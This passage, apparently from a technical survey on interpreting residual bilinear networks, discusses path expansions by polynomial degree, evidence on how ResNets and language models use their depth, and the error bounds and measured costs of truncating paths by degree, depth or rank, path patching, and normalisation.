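Veit and colleagues trained a new network with only 23 randomly chosen modules active in each batch, so that the typical path had 11 or 12 modules. Its error rate was 5.96%, compared with 6.10% for normal training, but the difference is not statistically significant. This shows that training doesn't need the longest paths. The result is weaker evidence about the trained network, because all 54 modules are still present at test time.

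*Multi-Residual Networks* (Abdi and Nahavandi, 2016) tested shallower networks with several residual functions side by side in each block, keeping the total at 1.7 million parameters. A 14-layer network with ten functions per block had an error rate of 6.42%, close to the 6.37% of a 110-layer network, so most of the depth was dispensable. Reducing the depth further to eight layers, with 23 functions per block, raised the error to 7.37%.

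The multiplication in step 4 also applies to bilinear networks, where each degree's share of the output depends heavily on the size of the layers' outputs. For example, if twelve layers each turn a single number x into x + λx², the terms of degree 1 to 4 have the coefficients 1, 12λ, 132λ² and 1,386λ³. Each coefficient is the earlier path count multiplied by the size of one path. For the input 1 and λ = 0.05, the output is 2.27, and degrees 1 to 3 supply 85% of it. If λ doubles to 0.1, the output is 19.66 and their share falls to 18%.

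Each additional degree roughly multiplies the number of terms by the number of layers, and the size of each term by a factor λ. Low degrees dominate if the number of layers times λ is well below 1. In a real network, the terms point in many directions and partly cancel, so high degrees probably take over at a larger value of this product.

### What deleting a layer removes

In a linear residual network, deleting one layer removes half of the chains. In a three-layer bilinear network, deleting any one layer leaves a two-layer network, which has only 6 of the original 42 paths (counting mirror images separately):

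| Degree | Paths in three layers | Paths left after deleting one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 6 | 2 |
| 4 | 9 | 1 |
| 5 to 8 | 23 | 0 |
| All | 42 | 6 |

The difference arises because each branch of a tree can use a different set of layers. In this network, 29 of the 42 trees use all three layers somewhere, while only one of the eight chains in a linear network does.

Deleting one layer from a twelve-layer bilinear network leaves fewer than one in 10⁴¹⁶ of all paths, but 92% of the quadratic paths survive, along with 83% of the cubic and 75% of the quartic ones. If a deep bilinear network barely changed after losing a layer, the high-degree paths through that layer would have to be small or cancel one another. Veit and colleagues explained the robustness of their network by the large number of paths that survive a deletion, but that explanation would not work here because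 almost none of the paths survive.

### Interactions among many blocks

In *Do ResNets Route?*, Yan, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a split whose parts add up to the network's output, unlike the paths of Veit and colleagues, and reached a very different conclusion. They ran two standard image classifiers with every combination of residual blocks switched on or off. ResNet-18 has 8 blocks, which required 256 runs for each of 10,000 images, and ResNet-34 has 16, which required 65,536 runs for each of 1,000 images.

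They calculated a term for every set of blocks from these runs by repeated subtraction, the same method used to separate paths by layer in the two-layer bilinear example. The order of a term is the number of blocks in its set.

In ResNet-18, the squared size of the terms peaked at order 5, and orders 1 to 3 together held only about 14% of the total, so short paths did not dominate. In ResNet-34, the peak was at order 10. Some of the largest terms were shared across images, while others varied from image to image. Images of the same class had more of their largest terms in common than images of different classes.

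A bilinear network can be split in the same way. The term for a set of k layers then contains paths of degree k + 1 to 2ᵏ, so order 5 would correspond to degrees 6 to 32. If residual bilinear networks behaved like these classifiers, their low-degree paths would make up a small part of the total.

However, random numbers would produce nearly the same peaks. A term of order k adds and subtracts 2ᵏ outputs. If the outputs for different combinations of blocks were unrelated random numbers with the same spread, the average squared size of a term would be proportional to 2ᵏ. Multiplying this by the number of sets of k blocks gives a total for each order, which peaks at orders 5 and 6 for 8 blocks and at order 11 for 16. For 8 blocks, orders 4 to 6 would hold 71.7% of the sum over all orders, and Yan and colleagues measured 71.6% for the score of the predicted class.

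The peaks may therefore mostly reflect how erratically a network behaves when half of its blocks are missing, which never happened during training. Yan and colleagues warn that the terms are not orthogonal, so their squared sizes are not shares of the output. The result does refute the idea that a residual network is close to a sum of small, separate corrections by individual blocks. It doesn't conflict with the deletion results, since a network can tolerate the loss of one block even if building it up from nothing involves large interactions between blocks.

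Yan and colleagues also multiplied the output of every block by a factor below 1 without retraining. At a factor of 0.1, the average order in ResNet-18 fell from 5.0 to 1.1, as expected from the λ example. But the predictions changed at much milder scaling. They agreed with the original ones for 94% of images at a factor of 0.95, 73% at 0.8 and 5% at 0.5. So low-order terms can dominate if the block outputs are scaled down enough, but they do not dominate in these networks as trained.

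### How language models use their depth

For language models, researchers have mostly asked whether later layers build on earlier ones. In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) ran most of their tests on Llama 3.1 70B, using ten random problems from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions. The size of each layer's output relative to the residual stream was fairly steady in the first half of the network, dropped sharply around the middle, and rose again only in the last few layers.

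Part of such a drop is expected. The stream grows as layers add to it, and each layer normalises its input, so a later layer has to produce larger outputs to have the same relative effect. Csordás and colleagues therefore also skipped one layer, let the change propagate, and measured how much the output of every later layer changed.

Skipping a layer in the first half affected later layers a lot, while skipping one in the second half affected them little. Skipping a layer in either half had about the same effect on the model's prediction for the current token. Skipping a second-half layer only for earlier tokens had almost no effect on later tokens, except for some layers at the very top.

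Late layers seem to mainly use what early layers computed and to mainly affect the output directly, so paths through two or more late layers would contribute little. In a bilinear stack, this would make B_j(x, B_i(x, x)) small whenever layers i and j are both late, and would shrink every larger tree that contains such a pair. But it would not limit the polynomial degree of what the first half of the network computes.

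Csordás and colleagues also tested whether models use more depth on harder problems. They found no shift towards later layers, either on questions that require several steps of factual reasoning or on mathematics problems of graded difficulty, with 20 examples per level. They then trained linear maps from every layer of a 1.5-billion-parameter model to every layer of an independently trained 14-billion-parameter model. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, which suggests that the larger model spreads similar computations over more layers. However, small models that they trained from scratch on mathematics did use more depth for later steps, so the architecture does not force a fixed use of depth.

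Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, extended these tests to the Qwen-2.5 family, from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. They defined the effective depth as the layer where the model stops building new features and starts refining its prediction, and measured it in three ways:

| Measure of the turning point | 1.5B model, 28 layers | 32B model, 64 layers |
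|---|---|---|
| Layer outputs start to reinforce the stream instead of erasing parts of it | 20 | 46 |
| The distance between the intermediate and the final prediction falls below half its maximum | 22 | 58 |
| More than 30% of the top five predicted tokens match the final ones | 23 | 60 |

These figures are for the instruction-tuned models on GSM8K. The first measure puts the turning point at about three quarters of the depth in both models. The other two put it later, especially in the larger model, leaving only a few layers for refinement. Versions of the models trained for long chains of reasoning showed no consistent increase, and neither did harder tasks. Hu and colleagues say their measures are somewhat unstable. For example, the second measure put the turning point of a 28-layer model at layer 1 on GSM8K but at layers 20 and 24 on two other tasks.

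*How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung and colleagues, 2025) describes prediction across layers as "Guess-then-Refine". The top predictions in early layers are mostly common words, and later layers replace them as they take in context. In its tests, the first token of a factual answer needed more layers than the tokens after it. *From Words to Amino Acids* (2026) reports that late layers also have a weak effect in ESM2, a family of protein models, and that this pattern grows stronger with model size. In ESM3, a related model, skipping layers in the first half also had little effect, unlike in ESM2.

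Late layers still contribute to the output. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) looked for sets of components that are sufficient for a particular prediction. It found 28 to 76% of these components in the last quarter of the layers, depending on the model, compared with the 25% expected from an even spread. The late components write directly to the output, so they get credit even if earlier layers determined the prediction. This fits Csordás and colleagues' finding that late layers are important for the output but not for each other.

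Similarity between layers is even harder to interpret. *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein, 2026) measured how similar the residual stream is at different layers of sixteen language models and converted the result into an effective number of distinct states. For models with at least 7 billion parameters and 32 to 64 layers, this number was between 1.15 and 2.30. Each state of the stream contains everything that earlier layers added, so neighbouring states are always similar, and a low number does not show that a model uses only about two of its layers. If all L layers wrote in unrelated directions, the number would still be only 2L/(L + 1), which is always below 2. Fifteen of the sixteen models were below that value, mainly because the outputs of different layers are correlated.

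None of these studies measured degree, and they could not have done so in an ordinary transformer. A path through few layers has a low degree only if each layer does. *How Linear Is a Transformer Feed-Forward Block?* (2026) fitted the best linear approximation to each of 36 MLP layers in standard models, then added a bilinear layer of rank 16. The bilinear layer helped little. In one layer of a Llama model, the linear fit left 61% of the variance unexplained, and adding the bilinear layer reduced this by only 0.4 percentage points. A rank of 16 is very low for such layers, so a larger bilinear layer might do better. But a short path through standard MLP layers can't yet be assumed to be quadratic or cubic.

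*How Do Deep Networks Encode and Selectively Use Information?* also found that, in an image model and two language models, the path through attention layers alone and the paths that mix attention and MLP layers partly cancelled each other.

### The missing measurement

No one appears to have published a measurement of how much each polynomial degree contributes in a trained residual bilinear transformer. *Tensor Methods for Language Models*, a survey from August 2026, lists only three substantive works on interpretability. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues had a suitable model, a two-layer transformer with bilinear attention, but they compared whole checkpoints rather than terms of different degree. For attention-only models, the nearest equivalent is the loss test of Elhage and colleagues, which sorts paths by depth rather than degree.

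The experiment itself would be cheap. One could start with a residual version of the house-number network, with three bilinear layers and built-in skip connections:

1. Train several copies from different random starting points, with the average image subtracted from every input.
2. Use the degree recursion to split each copy's output on test images into its eight degree components, at the cost of about eight ordinary runs.
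3. Add up the components from degree 1 to K, for every K from 1 to 8, and record the loss and accuracy of each partial sum.
4. Remove each component from the full output on its own and record the loss again. A component can matter a lot in one of these tests and little in the other if it overlaps with or cancels the rest.
5. Within the important degrees, separate the paths by layer.
6. Train separate networks limited to degree K and compare them with the partial sums from step 3.

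The last step is to distinguish what the task requires from what the network does. If a network limited to degree 2 scores 84% while the quadratic part of the full network scores only 50%, the full network relies on high degrees that the task mostly doesn't need. An untrained network would also be a useful baseline, since small random weights favour low degrees even before training.

The two-layer model of Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues would be a good next step. It took five hours to train on a single A10 graphics processor. Its query and key maps have biases, so all degrees from 1 to 25 can occur, and the recursion would have to track 25 components. The model normalises only once, just before the output, and divides every component by the same number, so the components still add up. A transformer with bilinear MLPs and softmax attention would require fixing the attention patterns first.

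If the partial sum up to degree 3 in a twelve-layer bilinear stack came close to the full network's loss, 79 paths would be enough to explain most of its predictions, and listing them would be practical. If the loss kept falling until degree 20 or 30, there would be too many paths to list individually, even though the expansion would still be exact.

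## How can paths be truncated or pruned, and at what cost?

Shortening the expansion leaves out some paths, which introduces an error in the output. One can drop all paths above a chosen degree or depth, lower the rank of the layers, or remove paths one at a time. Published tests on trained bilinear networks seem to cover only rank reduction. For the other methods, the error bounds below follow from algebra, and the measurements come from related architectures.

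These cuts are meant to leave something short enough to understand. Most of them don't reduce the compute needed to run a network. A normal run takes one pass through the layers, while calculating the components up to degree 3 takes about three.

### Cutting by degree

The error of a degree cut depends on how large the dropped terms can get. Let β be the strength of the strongest layer, meaning the smallest number for which

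‖B_l(x, y)‖ ≤ β‖x‖‖y‖

for every layer l and all vectors x and y. A path of degree k contains k copies of the input and k − 1 multiplications, so its length is at most β^(k−1)‖x‖^k. With s = β‖x‖, that is s^(k−1) times the length of the input. If there are c_k paths of degree k, counting mirror images separately, the length of the whole degree component is at most

c_k · s^(k−1)

times the length of the input. Adding up these numbers for all degrees above K bounds the error of a cut at degree K.

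The sum is easy to calculate without listing the path counts. Start with the number s, replace it by s + s² once per layer, subtract the first K terms of the resulting polynomial, and divide by s. There is also a simple formula. Since c_k is at most L^(k−1) for L layers, the dropped terms form at most a geometric series, and if Ls is below 1, the error is at most

(Ls)^K / (1 − Ls)

times the length of the input. For twelve layers and a cut at degree 3, the exact sum gives:

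| s | Largest possible error, as a multiple of the input's length |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0015 |
| 0.05 | 0.34 |
| 0.1 | 16 |

This bound holds for every input up to a given length, including inputs unlike anything in the training data. But it is useful only for networks that change their input modestly. If Ls is 1/2, for example, the whole network can at most double the length of its input.

β is also hard to calculate exactly. The product of the largest singular values of D, L and R is a safe substitute, but it is often much too large. For the first layer of the running example, this product is 10.8, while β is 2.29. Using the product would therefore make the range of inputs the bound covers almost five times smaller than necessary.

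### The same bound in continuous time

A residual network resembles a differential equation solved in steps, with each layer making a small change to the state. Mathematicians have studied how to truncate such equations by degree since Carleman's work in 1932. Carleman linearisation introduces a new variable for every product of coordinates, which turns a polynomial differential equation into an infinite linear system, and then drops all products above some degree N.

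*Explicit Error Bounds for Carleman Linearization* (Forets and Pouly, 2017) derives a bound for quadratic differential equations that depends only on the coefficients, the starting point and the time t. If the equation has no linear part, the bound is the formula above with K replaced by N, and Ls replaced by the product of the quadratic part's strength, the starting point's length and t. The limit on the number of layers therefore corresponds to a limit on time.

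Forets and Pouly tested the method on the Van der Pol oscillator, a standard nonlinear equation, truncating it at orders 2, 4 and 8. Higher-order truncations stayed accurate for longer but then diverged faster. Keeping more terms can therefore make the approximation worse outside the range where it converges.

Damping can extend this range. Forets and Pouly also give an error bound based on α, the largest size of the exact solution, and state that the error vanishes for all times as N grows if the linear part is damped. However, their formula implies this only if the damping is strong enough compared with α and the quadratic part. For example, the solution of x′ = −x − 10x² starting at 1 shrinks steadily towards zero, but the truncated solutions diverge as N grows for any time after about 0.1.

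*New convergence results for Carleman linearization* (2026) refines such bounds by tracking how error from the dropped degrees propagates to one chosen coordinate, and by using more information about the linear part. A similar calculation for a network might give a tighter bound for a single logit, especially if biases turn the skip connections into matrices that shrink the residual stream.

### When the terms cancel

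The simplest test case is a network on a single number in which each of three layers turns x into x + x². Its output is

x + 3x² + 6x³ + 9x⁴ + 10x⁵ + 8x⁶ + 4x⁷ + x⁸

At x = 0.1, the output is 0.1370, and dropping all terms above degree 3 loses 0.7% of it. At x = 1, the output is 42, and the same truncation loses 32. Both errors equal the bound because all the terms have the same sign.

At x = −0.5, even the sizes of the terms are a misleading guide to which ones can be removed. The quadratic and cubic components are 0.75 and −0.75, while the full output is −0.152. Keeping only the three largest components, of degree 2, 3 and 4, gives 0.5625, which has the wrong sign and almost four times the magnitude of the output. The quadratic and cubic components cancel, so removing both would leave the output unchanged, but removing just one would cause an error about five times the size of the output.

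Adding more degrees doesn't steadily improve the result either. At x = −1, the output is 0, but the sums up to degrees 1 through 8 are −1, 2, −4, 5, −5, 3, −1 and 0. The sum up to degree 4 is off by 5, while the input alone is off by 1. A low-degree sum that reproduces a network's output well on some inputs may therefore fail on others of similar size.

### Cutting by depth

Dropping paths by depth is easier, since one only has to stop the rerunning procedure of Elhage and colleagues after the chosen number of passes. For the three-layer example, allowing a depth of up to 2 gives

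x + x² + (x + x²)² + (x + 2x²)²

These are all the paths up to degree 3 and five of the nine quartic ones. The depth cut does better than the degree cut on all four test inputs:

| Input | Full output | Degree 3 or less | Depth 2 or less |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1370 | 0.1360 | 0.1365 |
| 1 | 42 | 10 | 15 |
| −0.5 | −0.152 | −0.5 | −0.1875 |
| −1 | 0 | −4 | 1 |

For negative inputs, the depth cut does better because it keeps whole squares. At x = −0.5, the second layer receives −0.5 + 0.25 = −0.25 and squares it to get 0.0625. A depth cut keeps this value, while a degree cut expands the square into 0.25 − 0.25 + 0.0625 and drops the last term, leaving zero.

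A cut at depth k keeps every path up to degree k + 1, so the degree bound with K = k + 1 also applies to it. But a depth cut mixes degrees, which makes the result harder to read as a polynomial. With twelve layers, a cut at depth 2 also keeps over four times as many paths as a cut at degree 3.

### A degree cut in a trained model

The closest trained example of a degree cut is a different kind of residual network. Meng, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Residual Matrix Product State for Machine Learning*, studied an image classifier based on matrix product states, which are chains of matrices from quantum physics. Each layer reads one pixel xₙ and turns a hidden vector h into h + xₙWₙh, so the whole network is

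(1 + x_N W_N) ⋯ (1 + x₂W₂)(1 + x₁W₁)h₀

where h₀ is a fixed starting vector. Each path picks a set of pixels and multiplies them, and its degree is the number of pixels in the set. The paths are chains, since each layer is linear in the hidden vector, and no pixel appears twice in a path. With the 784 pixels of a standard digit image, there are 306,936 quadratic paths and about 80 million cubic ones.

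The full model, trained with dropout, reached a test accuracy of 98.98% on MNIST (handwritten digits) and 90.76% on Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing). Meng and colleagues also plotted the accuracy of models cut after the first few orders and concluded that the low orders, especially the linear term, account for most of the model's improvement. They show these results only as curves and do not say whether they retrained the shortened models, so the curves may reflect either which orders the task requires or which orders the full model relies on.

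Small weight matrices are not enough to make the high-order terms fade, although this was expected. If every pixel were 1 and every matrix were the number 0.01, the output would be about 2,440 times h₀, and the terms up to degree 2 would add up to only 39.5 times h₀. In a real model, many pixels are zero and the terms point in different directions, so the high-order terms can be much smaller.

Listing the terms and calculating each one directly takes an amount of computation that grows exponentially with the order, which is why Meng and colleagues called truncation uneconomical. A degree recursion like the one for bilinear layers avoids this growth.

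Removing individual weights worked better. After the smallest weights were masked and the rest retrained, the model needed only about 10,000 weights to fit almost all of its training data, whereas the unpruned models had between 300,000 and 1.3 million. Masking a few weights even improved accuracy. However, removing individual weights doesn't necessarily remove whole paths.

One can also choose the degrees before training. *Residual Tensor Train* (Chen, Pan and Dong, 2021) adds skip connections to a similar chain so that it contains terms of every degree from 1 to the number of inputs. Deleting particular connections removes particular kinds of terms, and one choice leaves only the linear terms. A network trained this way has no truncation error because it never contained the unwanted terms, but it may learn a different solution from the full network.

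### Lowering the rank of a single layer

A rank cut keeps every path but simplifies the layers it passes through. For one output of a bilinear layer, the eigenvectors of the interaction matrix Q split the output into

xᵀQx = λ₁(v₁·x)² + λ₂(v₂·x)² + …

Keeping the r eigenvalues largest in absolute value gives the best rank-r approximation. The error on any input x is at most |λ_{r+1}|‖x‖², where λ_{r+1} is the dropped eigenvalue with the largest absolute value. The error equals this bound when x points along the eigenvector v_{r+1}.

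An approximation can be accurate on one input without having a useful guarantee for others. In the running example, the first output's matrix [1 2; 2 −1] has eigenvalues √5 and −√5. Keeping only the term for the positive eigenvalue gives 21.2 at (3, 1), close to the correct value of 20. But for an input along the other eigenvector, this approximation gives zero, while the true output is −√5 times the input's squared length.

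Pearce and colleagues found that trained layers are often much easier to truncate. In their digit classifiers, which had one bilinear layer, keeping only a few eigenvectors per digit reduced accuracy by about 0.01%. Models of different widths gave similar results. Weight decay during training reduced the number of important eigenvectors, while adding noise to the inputs increased it.

They also tested three language models with 6, 12 and 16 layers, using output features from sparse autoencoders at about two thirds of the depth. On inputs where a feature was active, the approximation from a single eigenvector correlated with the feature's true activation at about 0.65 on average. With two eigenvectors, most features had a correlation above 0.75.

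One of these features, in the 6-layer model, responds to negations such as "not" and raises the probability of positive words. Its matrix has one large positive eigenvalue, 0.62, and one large negative one, −0.66. A word feature with negative sentiment activates both eigenvectors equally, so their contributions cancel. If a negation is also present, the positive contribution outweighs the negative one. The two eigenvectors together approximate the feature fairly well, but dropping either one would destroy this mechanism.

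These correlations are weaker evidence than the accuracy on digits, because a correlation ignores errors of scale and Pearce and colleagues did not measure how replacing the real layers with the approximations changes the language models' loss. Low rank is also partly a property of the chosen output directions, which come from a sparse autoencoder. When they trained an autoencoder for 16 times as long, the average correlation with two eigenvectors rose from 0.17 to 0.59, although the autoencoder's reconstruction error hardly changed.

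In a deep network, the errors of the layers also add up along each path, so the cut affects low-degree paths least. If the cut changes every layer by at most 5% of β without making any layer stronger, the error bound is 5% for a path with one multiplication and 35% for a path of degree 8, which has seven multiplications.

### Lowering the rank of a whole stack

Pruning each layer separately ignores what the rest of the network does with that layer's output. Suppose one layer sends two signals to the next, with sizes 10 and 1, and the next layer multiplies them by 0.01 and 100. Pruning based on the first layer alone would drop the second signal because it is smaller, even though it contributes 100 to the result and the first contributes only 0.1.

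The algorithm that Dooms and colleagues used on their house-number network takes the whole stack into account. It has three steps:

1. **Orthogonalise.** Start at the input. Reshape each layer's tensor into a matrix and factor it as RQ, where the rows of Q are orthonormal. Keep Q as the new layer and multiply R into both inputs of the next one. The network still computes the same function, but all differences in scale move up to the final linear map.
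2. **Diagonalise.** Start at the output and work down. At each connection between layers, compute a Gram matrix that records how strongly the rest of the network uses each direction. Its eigenvectors are the new directions, and each eigenvalue is the share of the whole tensor's squared norm that passes through that direction.
3. **Truncate.** Keep the directions with the largest eigenvalues at each connection and merge the projection onto them into the layers on both sides.

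The time this takes is proportional to the number of layers and the fourth power of their width. For wide networks, memory is the bigger problem, because the number of entries in a layer's full tensor is the cube of the width.

In the three-layer network, Dooms and colleagues could remove about 70% of the dimensions without losing accuracy, and about 90% with a small drop. A separate singular value decomposition of each layer does not reveal this, because no single layer has a low rank. At the connection into the final linear map, the effective dimension is 229.2 with the separate decomposition and 5.7 with the whole-network method. The gap is also large at the inputs of the three layers.

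Without the constant coordinate, the effective dimension is about 14 throughout, which Dooms and colleagues think reflects the complexity of the dataset. The loss is less predictable than the accuracy. It dips after about 90% of the dimensions are removed. They are unsure why, but suggest that the cut may remove a long tail of spurious correlations.

Removing 70% of the dimensions can increase the number of weights if each layer is stored as a full tensor. Shrinking every connection from 256 to 77 dimensions gives a tensor with 77³ = 456,533 entries, while the original layer's two matrices have 131,584. Keeping the 256 hidden units and shrinking only the matrices around them would leave about 59,000 weights, or 45% of the original number.

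### What the rank bound guarantees

Dooms and colleagues bound the error of the whole tensor. A network with L layers unfolds into a tree with 2^(L+1) − 1 places where the cut applies. To keep the relative error of the tensor below ε, each connection may lose at most ε²/(2^(L+1) − 1) of its squared norm. For an error of 10%, this fraction is 0.07% with three layers and about 0.0001% with twelve.

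As printed, the condition uses the squared norms of the Gram matrices, which appears to be a mistake. The eigenvalues of a Gram matrix are already squared singular values, so the condition should sum them without squaring them again. For example, if one eigenvalue is 1 and a hundred others are each 0.01, dropping the small ones loses about 1% of the sum of squares but half of the actual squared norm.

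Even with this correction, the guarantee constrains outputs only weakly. The three-layer network multiplies eight copies of its input, including the constant, so the output error caused by a small error in the tensor can grow with the eighth power of the input's length. For an input of length 10, that is a factor of 100 million. Dooms and colleagues leave a bound on the loss to future work. Their accuracy results therefore support the cut on ordinary test images much more strongly than the bound supports it on unusual ones.

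The algorithm also needs care with built-in skip connections, which their network did not have. If a residual network is written as a plain stack on (1, x), its whole stream passes through every connection. Dropping a direction there would also remove it from the skip paths, so even the linear path x would lose part of the input. Lowering the rank of the layers without truncating the stream avoids this.

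### Why low rank does not reduce the number of paths

The number of paths depends only on how the layers connect. A three-layer residual network has 42 paths whether its layers have rank 256 or rank 2. Lowering the rank simplifies each path by reducing the number of products in it. If every layer has r hidden units, a path of degree d splits into at most r^(d−1) products of d linear functions. For a cubic path, going from 256 units to 10 reduces this maximum from 65,536 to 100.

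A path disappears only if a cut makes its contribution exactly zero. This happens if a layer loses all its weights, or if one layer no longer reads any direction that another writes to. In the house-number network, removing the few multiplications that remain in the first two layers would reduce the highest degree from 8 to 2, so a rank cut can make a later degree cut easier.

### Removing single paths

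Paths of the same degree may differ greatly in importance, so it can be better to choose them individually. For ordinary networks, the standard method is path patching. Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, generalised it to test any claim that a certain set of paths accounts for a network's behaviour:

1. Rewrite the network so that every route from the input to the output has its own copy of the input.
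2. Give the actual input to the routes that are supposed to matter, and a different input to all the others.
3. Measure how much the output changes, averaged over many pairs of inputs. If the claim is right, the average change is close to zero.

They tested Elhage and colleagues' explanation of induction heads on a two-layer attention-only model with eight heads per layer. On their scale, an explanation scores 0% if it is as inaccurate as ignoring the two induction heads, and 100% if it reproduces the model's loss on every token.

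| Paths allowed into the induction heads | Explained |
|---|---|
| Only those in the minimal explanation | 28.2% |
| Also paths through first-layer heads that read the relevant tokens | 48.6% |
| Also paths from a window of three recent tokens | 55.2% |
| Also paths for repeating any earlier token | 73.5% |

The minimal explanation leaves out most of what these heads do. One of them also copies words that tend to recur, such as names, even when the preceding words don't match.

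Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also tested GPT-2 small, a language model with 144 attention heads, on prompts that ended in a number and a hyphen. Keeping only the paths through two heads recovered 72.8% of the behaviour, and keeping those through eight heads recovered 98.0%. The researchers left all the MLP layers in place, so the remaining network was still large.

The choice of replacement matters too. Adding noise to the input of one head in GPT-2 small lowered the probability that the model would continue with a number from 88.1% to 82.5%. Using a different number instead left the probability almost unchanged, at 88.0%. That head may help the model recognise that the prompt contains a number, regardless of which one. The same issue arises in bilinear networks. A path such as (v·x)² is never negative, so deleting it shifts the average output, while replacing it with its value on another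 typical input does not.

Path patching also tests whether a set of paths is sufficient, but not whether it is complete. If several paths push the output toward the same answer, any majority of them can reproduce it, so the others look unnecessary even though they have the same effect.

### Patching trees

In a bilinear network, a route from one copy of the input to the output is only one branch of a path. If each route has its own copy, L layers produce 3^L copies, because each layer adds two new copies for every existing one. Two layers have nine copies but only six paths (counting mirror images separately). The copy that goes directly into the first input of B₂ appears in both B₂(x, x) and B₂(x, B₁(x, x)), so replacing it changes both a quadratic and a cubic path.

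To patch a single path, one has to replace all its leaves and no others. This is easy, because the paths add up: subtract the path's value on the actual input and add its value on the other one. In the running example, the cubic term is (16, 44) at (3, 1) and (0, 4) at (1, 1). Patching it changes the output from (104, 216) to

(104, 216) − (16, 44) + (0, 4) = (88, 176)

One can also replace a single leaf. If only the leaf that reaches B₂ through the skip connection comes from (1, 1), the cubic term becomes (16, 28). This shows how much the term depends on that leaf when the first layer's output is held fixed.

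A twelve-layer network has 79 merged paths up to degree 3, few enough to test individually but too many to test in every combination. The squared error from deleting any set of paths can be computed from a table of average inner products between the paths. It is the sum of all the entries whose row and column both belong to the set. Pairs of paths that cancel have negative entries, so the table also shows which paths to keep or delete together. The change in a classifier's loss has to be measured separately.

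### Unseen inputs

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues limit their claims to the distribution they tested, and they warn that paths may look unimportant there only because they cancel. In the three-layer example, where each layer maps x to x + x², the quadratic and cubic components nearly cancel for inputs near −0.5, so deleting both barely changes the output. At +0.5, they have the same sign and contribute 1.5 of the output of 3.04, so deleting them removes about half of it.

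The weights of a bilinear network provide a further check, because the deleted paths form a known polynomial whose size can be calculated even on inputs that never occur in the data. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues did a similar analysis of the difference between two networks. They trained a classifier on the digits 0 to 8, continued training with 9 included, and subtracted the first tensor from the second. A separately trained network's similarity to this difference fell when that network forgot the digit 9 and recovered when the network relearned it. One could treat the difference between a full network and its pruned version the same way, but the existing recursion cannot yet compare trees of different shapes.

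Deleting a path can cause a small average error over Gaussian inputs but a large error on rare inputs. Suppose the deleted path computes (v·x)² for an image with 1,024 pixels, where v has length 1. On standard normal inputs, its root-mean-square size is about 1.7. Such inputs typically have a length of 32, and an input of that length pointing along v would produce 1,024. A backdoor could use such a direction. Ruling this out requires a worst-case bound like the one for eigenvalues, and those bounds are usually very loose for deep networks.

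A cut is much easier to check on one input at a time. The difference between the outputs of the full and shortened networks is the exact contribution of everything left out. If that difference is large, the short explanation doesn't apply to that input. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues suggest using explanations in a similar way after deployment, to flag cases where a model gives a familiar answer for a different reason.

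## Does the expansion survive normalisation, softmax and other activations?

The exact expansion requires a network that only adds and multiplies. Most trained transformers also divide each residual stream by its own size, pass attention scores through softmax, and use activation functions such as Swish. None of these operations is a polynomial. Expanding such a network therefore requires holding something fixed, accepting a remainder, or changing the architecture.

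### Dividing by the size of the stream

Residual streams tend to grow as layers add to them, so most models normalise what each layer reads. RMSNorm, a common method in recent language models, divides a vector r with d coordinates by its root mean square:

r / √m(r), with m(r) = (r₁² + … + r_d²)/d + ε

The small constant ε prevents division by zero. RMSNorm then multiplies each coordinate by a learned number, but that step is linear and the next layer's weights can absorb it. Only the division prevents RMSNorm from being a polynomial. Its output stays bounded however long r becomes, whereas any non-constant polynomial grows without limit along some line.

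The division does have an infinite power series. For a single number and ε = 1,

x/√(x² + 1) = x − x³/2 + 3x⁵/8 − …

but this fails to converge once x is larger than 1 in absolute value. In general, the series around zero needs the mean square of the stream to be below ε, which is typically 0.00001 or less, so no realistic stream qualifies. One can expand around a typical mean square instead. That series converges only while the actual mean square stays below twice the typical one, and each further term raises the degree by two.

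Bilinear layers have an advantage here. The normalised stream enters both slots, so the two square roots multiply to m(r), and the layer with its skip connection computes

r + B(r, r)/m(r)

This is a ratio of polynomials. In the two-layer example with ε = 0, the input (3, 1) has a mean square of 5, so the first layer adds (20, 8)/5 = (4, 1.6) and the stream becomes (7, 2.6). Its mean square is 27.88, and the second layer adds (6.76, 18.2)/27.88, which is about (0.24, 0.65). The output is (7.24, 3.25), compared with (104, 216) without normalisation.

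Doubling the input to (6, 2) leaves the first layer's contribution at (4, 1.6), because B(r, r) and m(r) both quadruple. Rescaling the input therefore no longer separates terms by degree.

### Holding the scale fixed

One remedy is to run the model on an input, record m(r) at every layer, and treat the recorded numbers as constants. The trees stay the same, and each multiplication now also divides by the scale of its layer:

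| Path | Divided by | Contribution at (3, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| x | 1 | (3, 1) |
| B₁(x, x) | 5 | (4, 1.6) |
| B₂(x, x) | 27.88 | (0.04, 0.11) |
| 2B₂(x, B₁(x, x)) | 5 · 27.88 | (0.11, 0.32) |
| B₂(B₁(x, x), B₁(x, x)) | 5² · 27.88 | (0.09, 0.23) |

Up to rounding, these add up to the correct output. As with fixed attention patterns, the coefficients hold for only one input, and freezing them hides one kind of influence. Here, the first layer weakens the second by lengthening the stream. Dropping every path through the first layer from the table leaves (3.04, 1.11), but switching the first layer off and rerunning the network gives (3.2, 1.6), because the second layer then divides by 5 instead of 27.88.

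Using the same scale for all inputs avoids this problem. Batch normalisation, for example, estimates its scales from batches of training data, and implementations usually replace them with fixed averages after training. Dividing both inputs of a bilinear layer by a constant c is the same as dividing D by c², so the scale can be absorbed into the weights and the finite expansion holds for every input. However, a fixed scale does not adjust for unusually large inputs, so their high-degree terms can still become very large.

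Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues compromise by normalising only once in their two-layer language model with bilinear attention, just before the map to logits. They divide every token's stream by the root mean square of the first token's stream. The first token can attend only to itself, so its stream depends only on which token it is, and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens gives at most 4,096 possible scales. For all texts that begin with the same token, the logits are therefore an exact polynomial. The scale also can't change which token has the highest logit, since it divides every logit by the same positive number. But the layers run without any normalisation, and a two-layer model is weak evidence that a deep one would train this way.

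### Can RMSNorm be a tensor network?

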